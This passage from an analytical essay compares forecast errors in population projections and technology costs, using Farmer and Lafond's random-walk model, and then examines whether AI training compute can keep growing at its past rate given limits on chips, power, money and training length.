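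The rest was luck. There were about 750,000 more people of working age than the agency had projected, which nearly made up for the shortfall in children. All of them were born before the agency made its forecast, so its fertility assumption can't explain the difference. There must have been more immigration or fewer deaths than projected, or the starting count was too low. Son reports in *Population of South Korea at 38 Million in 2070* that the population was 51.84 million in 2020. That was about 400,000 above the projection. The population then began to shrink, while in the 2011 projection it kept growing until 2030, and the two totals happened to cross in 2022. The gap between them is now widening. If the agency's later forecast of 51.31 million for 2030 is right, the old one will be 1.7 percent too high.

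The gap will widen for decades, because girls who were not born in the 2010s can't become mothers in the 2040s. The 2011 projection still had 285,000 annual births in 2060, but actual births were already below that in 2022. A projection's accuracy after 11 years is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate after 50, and the error was visible in births long before it appeared in the total population.

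### When world population will peak

The same weakness underlies the current disagreement over when the world's population will peak. In *Terra Incognita*, first circulated in August 2026, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that world fertility is probably already below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. That level is about 2.1 children per woman in rich countries, but they put it nearer 2.2 for the world because more children die young in poor countries.

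Their case depends largely on how widespread the decline in fertility has become. They fitted a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries since 1950. The model has one component common to all countries and a separate trend for each. The common component peaked in 1978. Of the separate trends, 219 are now downward and none is levelling off. The fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, where earlier forecasters had expected higher fertility to keep the world average up.

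*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports the two economists' most direct evidence against the UN's projections. In recent data, 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. The economists expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN's main projection has it peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

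The shortfall is large for such a short horizon, but those 37 countries were projected to have only about 17.7 million births (1.65 million divided by 9.3 percent), compared with roughly 130 million worldwide. Countries that publish birth counts quickly may also differ from those that don't. *Human Extinction* (2025) cites a finding that civil registration of births across 194 countries was only 77 percent complete. It also lists three current estimates of world fertility, ranging from 2.2 to 2.29 births per woman, so whether the world has already fallen below replacement level depends partly on which estimate one uses.

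The UN's higher forecast partly depends on fertility recovering where it is now very low. *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, from the US think tank AEI, quotes the UN's assumption that in countries whose populations have already peaked, fertility will rise gradually to 1.4 children per woman by 2100, with a 95 percent range of 1.2 to 1.8. The UN bases this on the experience of 39 countries where fertility had already declined.

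It is reasonable to expect birth rates to recover somewhat. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* distinguishes the birth rate in a given period from the number of children that a generation of women eventually has. When women postpone having children, the period rate falls for a while, even if they later have just as many, and it should recover once the postponement stops. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick accept this and expect a small rebound, but not much more without a large change in society. They guess that East Asia's rate will stay near 1.

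Most past recoveries in fertility have faded. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) looks at 55 countries and territories where fertility was below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them, fertility later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, the kind of rebound the UN assumes. But in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5, and more than half of the 55 are now at or below their lowest level up to 2006. This is fairly strong evidence against a lasting return to 1.5 or higher, but weaker evidence against the UN's assumption, because 1.4 is already below 1.5. The paper's 15-year forecasts have more populations below 1.5 than the UN's do, but fewer below 1.3 than those of the Global Burden of Disease project, another major source of fertility forecasts.

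The UN's projections have moved closer to those of its critics. The 2019 revision projected that world population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing. The 2022 revision projected a peak of 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. The 2024 revision projected 10.2 billion for 2100, which was 700 million lower than the UN had expected in 2013, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024). Forecasters call this kind of slow adjustment "assumption drag". They treat a new trend as a temporary fluctuation, keep the old assumption, and correct it a little at a time. This pattern makes another cut likely. As of September 2026, the UN still listed *World Population Prospects 2024* as its current edition, so its published figures do not reflect the most recent birth data.

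A rough calculation shows how much of the dispute the missing births can explain. The world has about 16 births a year for every thousand people. If births everywhere were 9.3 percent below the UN's forecast, annual population growth would be about 0.15 percentage points lower. If growth started at 0.9 percent a year and fell by 0.015 points annually, the population would peak after 60 years. Lowering growth by 0.15 points in every year would bring the peak forward to year 50 and make the peak population 8 percent smaller. Growth is so slow in the decades around the peak that a tiny change in the rate moves the date by years.

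By that calculation, a worldwide shortfall as large as the one in the 37 countries would account for about ten of the thirty years in dispute, or somewhat more after allowing for the smaller number of future mothers. The rest depends on fertility falling further below the UN's projected path. In an earlier forecast quoted by AEI, Fernández-Villaverde put the peak at around 2055 and noted that this matches the UN's own low-fertility scenario. The two sides therefore disagree about which fertility assumption is most likely, not about how to calculate a population from it.

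The two forecasts for 2085 differ by well over a billion people, which matters to anyone who needs to know how many people will be alive then. *After the Spike*, a book excerpted in Literary Hub, compares several groups' forecasts of when the population will peak. It argues that a difference of twenty years "is not really a difference" on the timeline of humanity, since every group expects the peak to come this century. That is reasonable for a historian of the species.

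## Putting population and AI errors on one scale

Rival forecasts of when world population will peak differ by about thirty years, but the peak populations they predict differ by only about 14 percent. A forecast of training compute can be far off in amount but close in date, so whether population or AI looks easier to forecast depends on whether errors are measured in amount or in years.

### Level, share of change and timing

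Call the value on the date of the forecast S, the forecast value F and the actual value A.

The error in level compares the forecast, F, with the actual value, A, and ignores where the series started. Demographers usually give it as a percentage of A. This works well for small errors but is lopsided for large ones, because a forecast three times too high has an error of 200 percent and one three times too low has an error of 67 percent. The logarithm of F/A gives both errors the same size. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used a logarithmic error of this kind to score forecasts of technology costs.

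The error as a share of change divides the logarithmic miss by the logarithmic change that the forecaster expected:

|ln(F/A)| / |ln(F/S)|

A value of 0.2 means the error was a fifth of the expected growth or decline. Statisticians have long used benchmarks in a similar way. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman proposes dividing forecast errors by the average error within the data used to make the forecast.

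The timing error is how many years early or late the series reaches F. Granger and Jeon (2003), in *A time-distance criterion for evaluating forecasting models*, proposed judging forecasts by their distance in time.

Suppose a demographer projects that a country's population will grow by 2 percent a year, and it grows by 1.6 percent. After five years the projection is 2 percent too high, which is the median error for five-year country projections. Now suppose a forecaster expects AI training compute to grow fivefold a year, and it grows fourfold.

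| After five years | Population | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast multiple of starting value | 1.104 | 3,125 |
| Actual multiple | 1.083 | 1,024 |
| Error in level | 2% | 205% (a factor of 3.05) |
| Error as a share of forecast change | 20% | 14% |
| Timing error | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |

The population forecast's error in level is about a hundredth of the AI forecast's, but the population forecast does somewhat worse on the other two measures. Its 2 percent error is about one year's growth at the projected rate. The country is growing more slowly than projected, so it needs slightly more than a year to make up the difference.

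The compute error is hypothetical, but fourfold growth is the low end of Epoch AI's range, so an error of this size is plausible. The population result also depends on the choice of average. The mean error across countries at five years is 4.8 percent, which would be nearly half of the projected growth.

The share-of-change and timing measures usually agree because both compare the miss with how fast the series changes. If a series grows steadily and the forecast is too high by a share *s* of the expected change, the series reaches the forecast level τ*s*/(1 − *s*) years late, where τ is the horizon in years. For compute, the delay is 5 × 0.139 / 0.861, or 0.8 years.

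Neither measure works for a series that hardly changes. If a country's population is projected to grow by only 0.1 percent a year, an error of 2 percent after five years is four times the projected change and equals twenty years of projected growth. If the population shrinks instead, it may never reach the projected level. Hyndman criticizes many recommended measures of accuracy for giving infinite or undefined values in common situations, as these two can. For a nearly stationary population, the error in level is the only useful measure of the three.

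The economist Clive Granger argued that people should, where possible, judge forecasts by the results of the decisions they lead to (Clements, 2017, *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*). By that standard, anyone who has to supply a quantity, such as an electricity company or a school or pension planner, needs the error in level. If an electricity company builds for three times the demand that arrives, two-thirds of its new capacity will stand idle, and the company will have to pay for it in the meantime even if demand catches up within a year. A regulator whose rules apply to models above a compute threshold needs the timing error, as does a safety team that must have a defence ready before models reach some level of ability. For them, being a year late may be much worse than being a year early. The share of change is most useful for comparing forecasts of different series,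 because it shows how much of the expected movement the forecaster got wrong.

### How errors should grow with the horizon

Technology costs have a long enough record to show how quickly forecast errors grow, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used it to build and test a general model of forecast error. Their data are mostly the inflation-adjusted costs of one unit of a product, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. The model is a random walk with drift:

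*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the natural logarithm of the unit cost in year *t*, and μ is the drift, or average yearly change, which is negative if costs are falling. The last term, *n*ₜ, is that year's random shock. Shocks follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, so K is the volatility of the series. In a single year, costs typically depart from their average change by about 5 percent if K is 0.05, and by a factor of 1.27 if K is 0.24.

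Most earlier researchers had fitted a straight line through the logarithms of past costs. In that model, costs are expected to return to the line after a bad year, but in a random walk the shock is permanent. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest cost rather than from the fitted line. Farmer and Lafond found that this gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

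To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. The estimated drift is the average yearly change over the last *m* years, which is the latest value minus the value *m* years earlier, all divided by *m*.

Such a forecast can be wrong even if the trend never breaks, because new shocks will arrive and because past shocks affected the estimate of the drift. The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of future shocks contribute τK² to the variance of the forecast error. The average of *m* past shocks has a variance of K²/*m*, and the forecaster multiplies the estimated drift by τ, so the error in the drift contributes τ²K²/*m*. The total variance is K²(τ + τ²/*m*).

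The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same *m* changes, and a short record can make a series look much calmer than it is. Allowing for this gives

expected squared error = K² (τ + τ²/*m*) (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3)

where K is now the estimated volatility. (Strictly, the formula gives the average squared error after dividing each error by its own estimate of K.) The square root is the typical error in logarithms. The model treats the latest recorded cost as correct, so any base error comes on top.

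Future shocks and the misjudged drift contribute equally to the expected squared error when the horizon is as long as the record (τ = *m*). At much shorter horizons, future shocks dominate, and forecasting four times as far ahead doubles the typical error. The misjudged drift dominates at much longer horizons, where the typical error grows in proportion to the horizon. With five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the misjudged drift contributes twice as much as future shocks.

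### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, many of them chemicals, but also including milk, beer, hard disks and DNA sequencing. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For each of the other 53, they went back to every year with enough earlier data, estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool all 53 technologies in one test.

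The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, the tendency of one good year to follow another. They extended the model so that part of each shock carries over into the next year:

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = μ + *v*ₜ + θ*v*ₜ₋₁

In this version, *v*ₜ is the new shock and θ is the share that carries over. With θ set to 0.63 for every technology, the model matched the errors at all 20 horizons to within sampling error. Farmer and Lafond had chosen 0.63 to make the errors match, so agreement on their average size is to be expected. But the same value also reproduced how the errors grew and how they were distributed, which the fitting did not guarantee. Averaging the values estimated for individual technologies gave only about 0.25, and that value failed their test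 of the distribution.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler approximation for long records and long horizons. Autocorrelation multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63 this factor is 1.9, which makes the typical logarithmic error 38 percent larger.

Several of the 53 series contain structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond's model has no term for breaks, but they kept these series in the test, so the measured errors include those caused by breaks. They concluded that breaks are too small and too rare to prevent useful forecasting. Their best evidence is that forecasts improved as they used longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes in their main comparison. If growth rates had shifted often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

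This claim is about thousands of forecasts taken together. A break in the trend can still make a forecast of a single series badly wrong, and AI forecasters have only a few series. The pooled forecasts also tended to overestimate progress at long horizons, although the bias was not statistically significant at horizons of up to 11 years.

The method has performed well since. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, still use it and report that later renewable costs have typically been within its 95 percent ranges. Climate-economy models did much worse on solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of solar system costs for 2010 to 2020 from nine modelling teams. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year, but the average projected decline was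 2.6 percent a year, and every projection was below 6 percent.

At those rates, the average projection for 2020 was nearly four times too high. The error was five times the projected change, and costs reached the projected level about eight years early. The modellers meant their figures as scenarios rather than forecasts, but anyone who used them for planning would have been wrong by all three measures.

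### Transistors, memory chips and plastic

Transistors and DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, are the closest of Farmer and Lafond's technologies to AI hardware. The cost of a transistor had a drift of −0.50 (a fall of about 39 percent a year) and a volatility of 0.24 over 38 years of data. For DRAM, the drift was −0.45 and the volatility was 0.38 over 37 years. Putting these values into the formulas gives the typical errors below. The timing error here is the typical miss divided by average yearly progress.

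| Series and horizon | Error in level | Share of forecast change | Timing error | Error in level if θ = 0.63 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors, 5 years | 1.8× | 24% | 1.2 years | 2.2× |
| Transistors, 10 years | 2.4× | 18% | 1.8 years | 3.3× |
| DRAM, 5 years | 2.5× | 42% | 2.1 years | 3.4× |
| DRAM, 10 years | 4.1× | 31% | 3.1 years | 6.6× |

About one forecast in three should miss by more than this. The last column may be too pessimistic for the two chip trends, because the carry-over estimated from each trend's own record was below 0.2.

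As the forecast horizon lengthens, the error in level grows but shrinks as a share of the total change, because progress accumulates every year while good and bad shocks partly cancel. A ten-year forecast of transistor costs is therefore worse than a five-year one for someone budgeting for chips, but it predicts a larger share of the total change in cost.

Even a long and fairly steady trend can leave a forecast very uncertain. Solar modules had become about 10 percent cheaper each year, with a volatility of 0.15. Using 33 yearly changes and the larger value of θ, Farmer and Lafond still estimated a probability of about 5 percent that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

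Their rule also allows a direct comparison with population. The National Research Council's simple extrapolations used the same method as Farmer and Lafond's main test and had a mean country error of 2.6 percent after five years. For a country growing by 2 percent a year, that is about a quarter of the expected change. The plastic PVC became about 7 percent cheaper each year, with a volatility of 0.06. By the simple formula, the same method would typically miss PVC's cost after five years by about 21 percent, or more than half of the expected change.

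The technology figure is a root mean square, which is higher than a mean because it gives extra weight to large errors, but the difference is too small to explain the gap. Even after adjusting for how fast each one changes, a population growing at that speed is easier to extrapolate than the cost of PVC.

### Faster progress is less steady

The technologies that improved fastest were also the most volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the relationship:

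K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement)

The rate is the drift with its sign reversed. This line accounts for 87 percent of the variation in volatility among the technologies. DRAM falls close to the line, but transistors were much less volatile than it predicts for their rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern beforehand. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

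Whatever the cause, a fast technology will look unpredictable if one judges forecasts only by their error in level. For example, two technologies could lie exactly on the line, each with 20 yearly changes on record, with one improving at a logarithmic rate of 0.05 a year and the other at 0.50. After five years, the typical forecast error is 17 percent for the slow one and a factor of 2.9 for the fast one. Measured in time, though, the slow one has the larger error, at 3.1 years of average progress compared with 2.1 for the fast one.

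The line can't be extended safely to training compute. DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the sample, improved at a rate of 0.84 a year, while fivefold yearly growth in compute is a rate of 1.61. Training compute is also a different kind of quantity from a unit cost.

### Does progress follow time or production?

Farmer and Lafond's model is a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall at a steady average rate over time. The main alternative is Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. It is named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes in the 1930s. If Wright's law is right, progress will slow when an industry stops expanding quickly, whereas under Moore's law it will continue at the same average rate.

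Nagy and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the laws. The economist William Nordhaus's formula, which combines time and production, fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors in forecasts.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly because production usually grew exponentially too. Suppose the logarithm of cumulative production rises by *r* a year, and ω is the change in log cost for each unit of that rise. Wright's law then gives a steady yearly change in log cost of

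μ = ω*r*

which is Moore's law. For transistors, Lafond and colleagues estimated ω at −0.849 and *r* at 0.582. Their product is −0.494, almost exactly the measured drift of −0.498.

Cumulative production is also much smoother than yearly production, since one unusual year adds little to the total of all past years. By their approximation, if production grows by 10 percent a year, cumulative production is less than a quarter as volatile as yearly production. It grows so steadily that its effect can hardly be distinguished from the effect of time in the data. In their own test on 51 technologies, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than extrapolation over time, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

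The laws are easier to tell apart in wartime production, because governments ordered weapons for reasons that had little to do with their cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used data from the Second World War and found that the passage of time and production experience contributed roughly equally to falling costs.

The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law will matter more when growth in production slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036 if they kept expanding at current rates, so growth has to slow before then. Their median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower expansion. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty in either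 forecast, and which method is best remains an open question. An AI forecaster who expects spending to slow faces the same choice with much less data.

### What the model can't settle for AI

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on unit costs. Hardware price-performance is the closest AI equivalent, since it is roughly the inverse of a unit cost. Training compute is more like a quantity produced, because it rises partly as a result of companies deciding to spend more. A benchmark score with a maximum of 100 percent can't follow a random walk with steady upward drift for long.

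The test also left out technologies that did not improve, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies using each one's full record, but someone forecasting partway through it could not have known which trends would turn out to be significant. Way and colleagues write that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs, and that only a select group improves persistently. The good results therefore apply to technologies already known to belong to that group. Researchers choose AI series in much the same way, by looking for quantities that have grown quickly.

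The formula also works poorly on very short records. It divides by *m* − 3, so it needs more than three yearly changes, and just above that minimum it gives very wide errors. At an estimated volatility of 0.24, the typical five-year error is a factor of 4 with four yearly changes and a factor of 1.8 with the 37 available for transistors. Quarterly data give more points, but they don't show how growth varies over a longer span of years.

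A total can also depart from its trend when none of its parts does. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm have shown no lasting decline. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. They expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. The decline slows because the costs are added together. Training compute is instead the product of the number of chips, their speed and the length of training, so it grows at a steady rate if each of those does.

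## Whether training compute will keep growing at its past rate

Researchers disagree even on how fast training compute has grown so far. Their main estimates for the years since 2010 range from about 2-fold to more than 11-fold growth a year, depending on which models they count and which year they start from.

### Estimates of the past rate

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018, gave one of the earliest estimates of past growth and also the highest. It found that the compute in the largest well-known training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Most of the increase came from using more chips at once. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics chips in under a week, while large runs from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 chips.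 OpenAI expected cost and physics to end the trend eventually, but thought it could last several more years.

The record for training compute barely rose over the next three years. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why, using data on 123 notable systems where OpenAI had used 15. They found that training compute doubled every 21 months until about 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 5.7 months after that. A forecaster who extended the old trend from 2010 to 2020 would have expected 50-fold growth, whereas the new trend gave about two-million-fold growth.

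From late 2015, a few companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times more compute than anyone else. Compute for these very large models doubled only every 10 months. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI's line was too steep because it ran from ordinary models at the start to very large ones at the end. They were not confident that the two groups are distinct, and said the slower growth of the large models might be noise.

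By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as much data. It defined frontier models as those in the top ten for training compute when they came out, and found that their compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since about 2018, more slowly than before. That figure excludes two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the best fit to 3.3-fold a year. Over five years, compute would grow more than three times as much at the higher rate as at the lower one.

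Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Training compute for language models similarly grew about tenfold a year while they caught up with the largest systems in other fields, then about fivefold a year from mid-2020. In this series, very fast growth has usually happened while systems were catching up with the available hardware or with larger systems, and has ended once they caught up.

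In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a total increase of about 10,000-fold among the five largest language models. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates 3.5-fold a year by fitting a line to twelve models between AlexNet and the largest runs of 2026, although growth between the two end points of the data is nearer 4.8-fold a year. By 2035, training runs would be 25 times larger if compute grew 5-fold a year than if it grew 3.5-fold.

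| Estimate | Models and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems, 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | All notable models, 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Very large models, 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
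| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten, 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, 2026 | Twelve models, 2012–2026 | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

### How forecasts based on these rates would have done

At the rate OpenAI reported in 2018, training compute would grow 205,000-fold in five years. At 5-fold a year, it would grow 3,125-fold, so the forecast would have been 66 times too high. The error is bad but not absurd by the other two measures: it is 34 percent of the expected change on a logarithmic scale, and compute would reach the forecast level 2.6 years late.

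That score overstates the forecast's accuracy because it is calculated from a typical large model. A forecaster who started from AlphaGo Zero, which held the actual record, would have done far worse. GPT-4 came out 65 months later and used about 100 times as much compute. At the 2018 rate, the increase would have been about 570,000-fold, more than 5,000 times too high. Farmer and Lafond's advice to start from the latest value works for unit costs, but it is risky for a series of records, where the latest value may come from one company's unusually expensive project.

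A forecaster in February 2022 could have used either of two growth rates from Sevilla and colleagues. Extended to November 2026, the rate for ordinary models gives 1,024-fold growth and the rate for very large models gives 54-fold. If compute actually grew fivefold a year, the true figure was about 2,100-fold. The forecast from ordinary models would then have been about half the true value, or about five months behind, while the one from very large models would have been 39 times too low. Sevilla and colleagues had reasonable grounds for focusing on the very large models, but the rate for those models would have been the wrong one to use for forecasting the frontier.

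Epoch AI ran a similar check. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4- to 5-fold a year predicts the training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both released in 2023, to within a factor of 2, but that rate was estimated from data that included both models. Data from before GPT-3 could have given a rate of 3.2-fold a year (all notable models) or 6.9-fold (frontier models). Forecasts for the two models at those rates range from about 3 times too low to about 5 times too high, an error equal to a year or less of fivefold growth. This second test is the fairest available, and it suggests that a careful extrapolation of training compute over three or four years can be accurate to within about a year, as long as the trend doesn't break.

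### Longer training runs

Training compute has grown through more chips, better chips and longer runs, and longer runs have the nearest limit. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical.

The reason is that better chips and algorithms keep arriving. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of *T* years has to start *T* years before that date, with the chips and methods of the time. If the two together improve at a continuous rate *g*, effective compute at the end is proportional to

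*T* × e^(−*gT*)

This is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and chip price-performance grows by a factor of 1.35, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best training length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

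If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. The fall could be larger, because Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, and removing a third of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) would leave 2.9-fold a year. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites.

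If AI sped up research so that algorithmic efficiency grew ninefold a year instead of threefold, the best run length under this formula would drop to less than five months. Developers would then have a reason to train for less time, so training compute could grow more slowly even while AI progress sped up.

### More chips and larger sites

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. However, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

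Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips for a while if the largest run takes a growing share of them. That share still seems tiny. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 30 percent of that speed, one chip does about 4.7 × 10²¹ operations in six months. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes that the largest run of 2026 will use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 64,000 H100s over that period. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. The largest run would therefore use about 0.4 percent of the total, and that share could double every year for four years and still be below 10 percent.

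No developer has access to all the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and most of the world's AI chips probably belong to neither OpenAI nor its main rivals. A company also needs many of its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

Individual supercomputers have grown more slowly than training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading machines has doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. If runs also become 1.4 times longer each year, training compute grows 3.5-fold a year, not 5-fold. The paper nevertheless concludes that the machines have kept pace with the largest runs. Developers may have closed the gap by using more of each machine for their largest runs, but they can't continue once a run uses the whole machine. In the long run, training compute can't grow much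 faster than the supply of chips.

### Power and money

The power needs of the leading supercomputers have doubled every 13 months. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt, so at that rate the largest in 2030 would need about 13 gigawatts. All the AI chips Epoch AI was tracking at the start of 2026 together drew a little over 10 gigawatts. A company could divide the load among sites in different places, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that growth at current rates is technically feasible until around 2030. Experts disagree about what happens after that, mainly because of energy and the supply of good training data.

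Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, while better chips have increased computing per dollar about 1.4-fold a year. Together, these make training compute grow roughly 5-fold a year. If spending only doubled each year, compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) projects that a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach a trillion dollars about five and a half years later. The world's capital spending on AI is now approaching a trillion dollars a year. AI would have to become a much larger part of the economy for the cost of a run to keep growing that fast far into the 2030s. The paper suggests that growth may already be slowing as power, capital and data become the main limits.

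Money looks like less of a problem for the next year or two. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Most of the lenders have some protection, because Google and the chip supplier Broadcom will cover part of the losses if the tenants stop paying. But investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected part of the debt.

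The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is now the main bottleneck. It cites estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion and that meeting demand in 2030 could take nearly $7 trillion. The disagreement is partly about dates, because lenders' willingness to finance one company's expansion in 2026 doesn't show that they will finance one a hundred times larger later.

### Chips already installed and people already born

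Demographers can base their projections partly on people who are already alive. In the World Bank projection described earlier, people alive in 1998 would make up a third of the world's population in 2050. Installed AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continues, the chips now in use will make up a third of the total in about 14 months, even if none of them wears out. After five years, they will make up less than 1 percent. The existing stock of chips is therefore of very little use for predicting the stock five years from now.

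Sites under construction let us forecast somewhat further ahead. A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so nearly every site of that size due to be running by the end of 2028 must already be under way. But most of the chips inside will be bought later. In Anthropic's case, lenders are releasing $34.5 billion for chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with roughly $24 billion due by summer 2027. This commitment is firm by industry standards, but it covers only about a year.

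The known sites are large enough for the trend to continue. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 30 percent of peak speed, it could do about 7 × 10²⁷ operations in six months, or 23 times as many as the run assumed for 2026. That is enough for almost two years of fivefold annual growth. Meta's Hyperion site, expected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, would extend this to about the end of 2028. If the largest runs of 2026 were three times as large as assumed, the trend would reach the limit of the same capacity eight months sooner.

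Progress may be uneven within that period. In posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts that no site will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the largest sites will return to their trend in late 2027 or early 2028. A forecaster who looked only at 2027 could easily mistake the pause for a break in the trend.

All of this sets only an upper limit on training compute, because the owner of a data centre can use all of the centre, or none of it, for a single training run.

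### What a few companies can change

OpenAI made such a choice with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the company trained it with less compute than its predecessor because it was concentrating on post-training, the later stage that includes teaching a model to reason, and did this with a smaller model. Every earlier GPT had used more compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on the trend set by earlier GPT models.

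Companies can do this because a final training run takes only part of their computing budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, whereas *Sovereign by necessity?* puts individual training programmes in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company in this position can shrink its next run to make room for experiments, or enlarge it without buying more chips.

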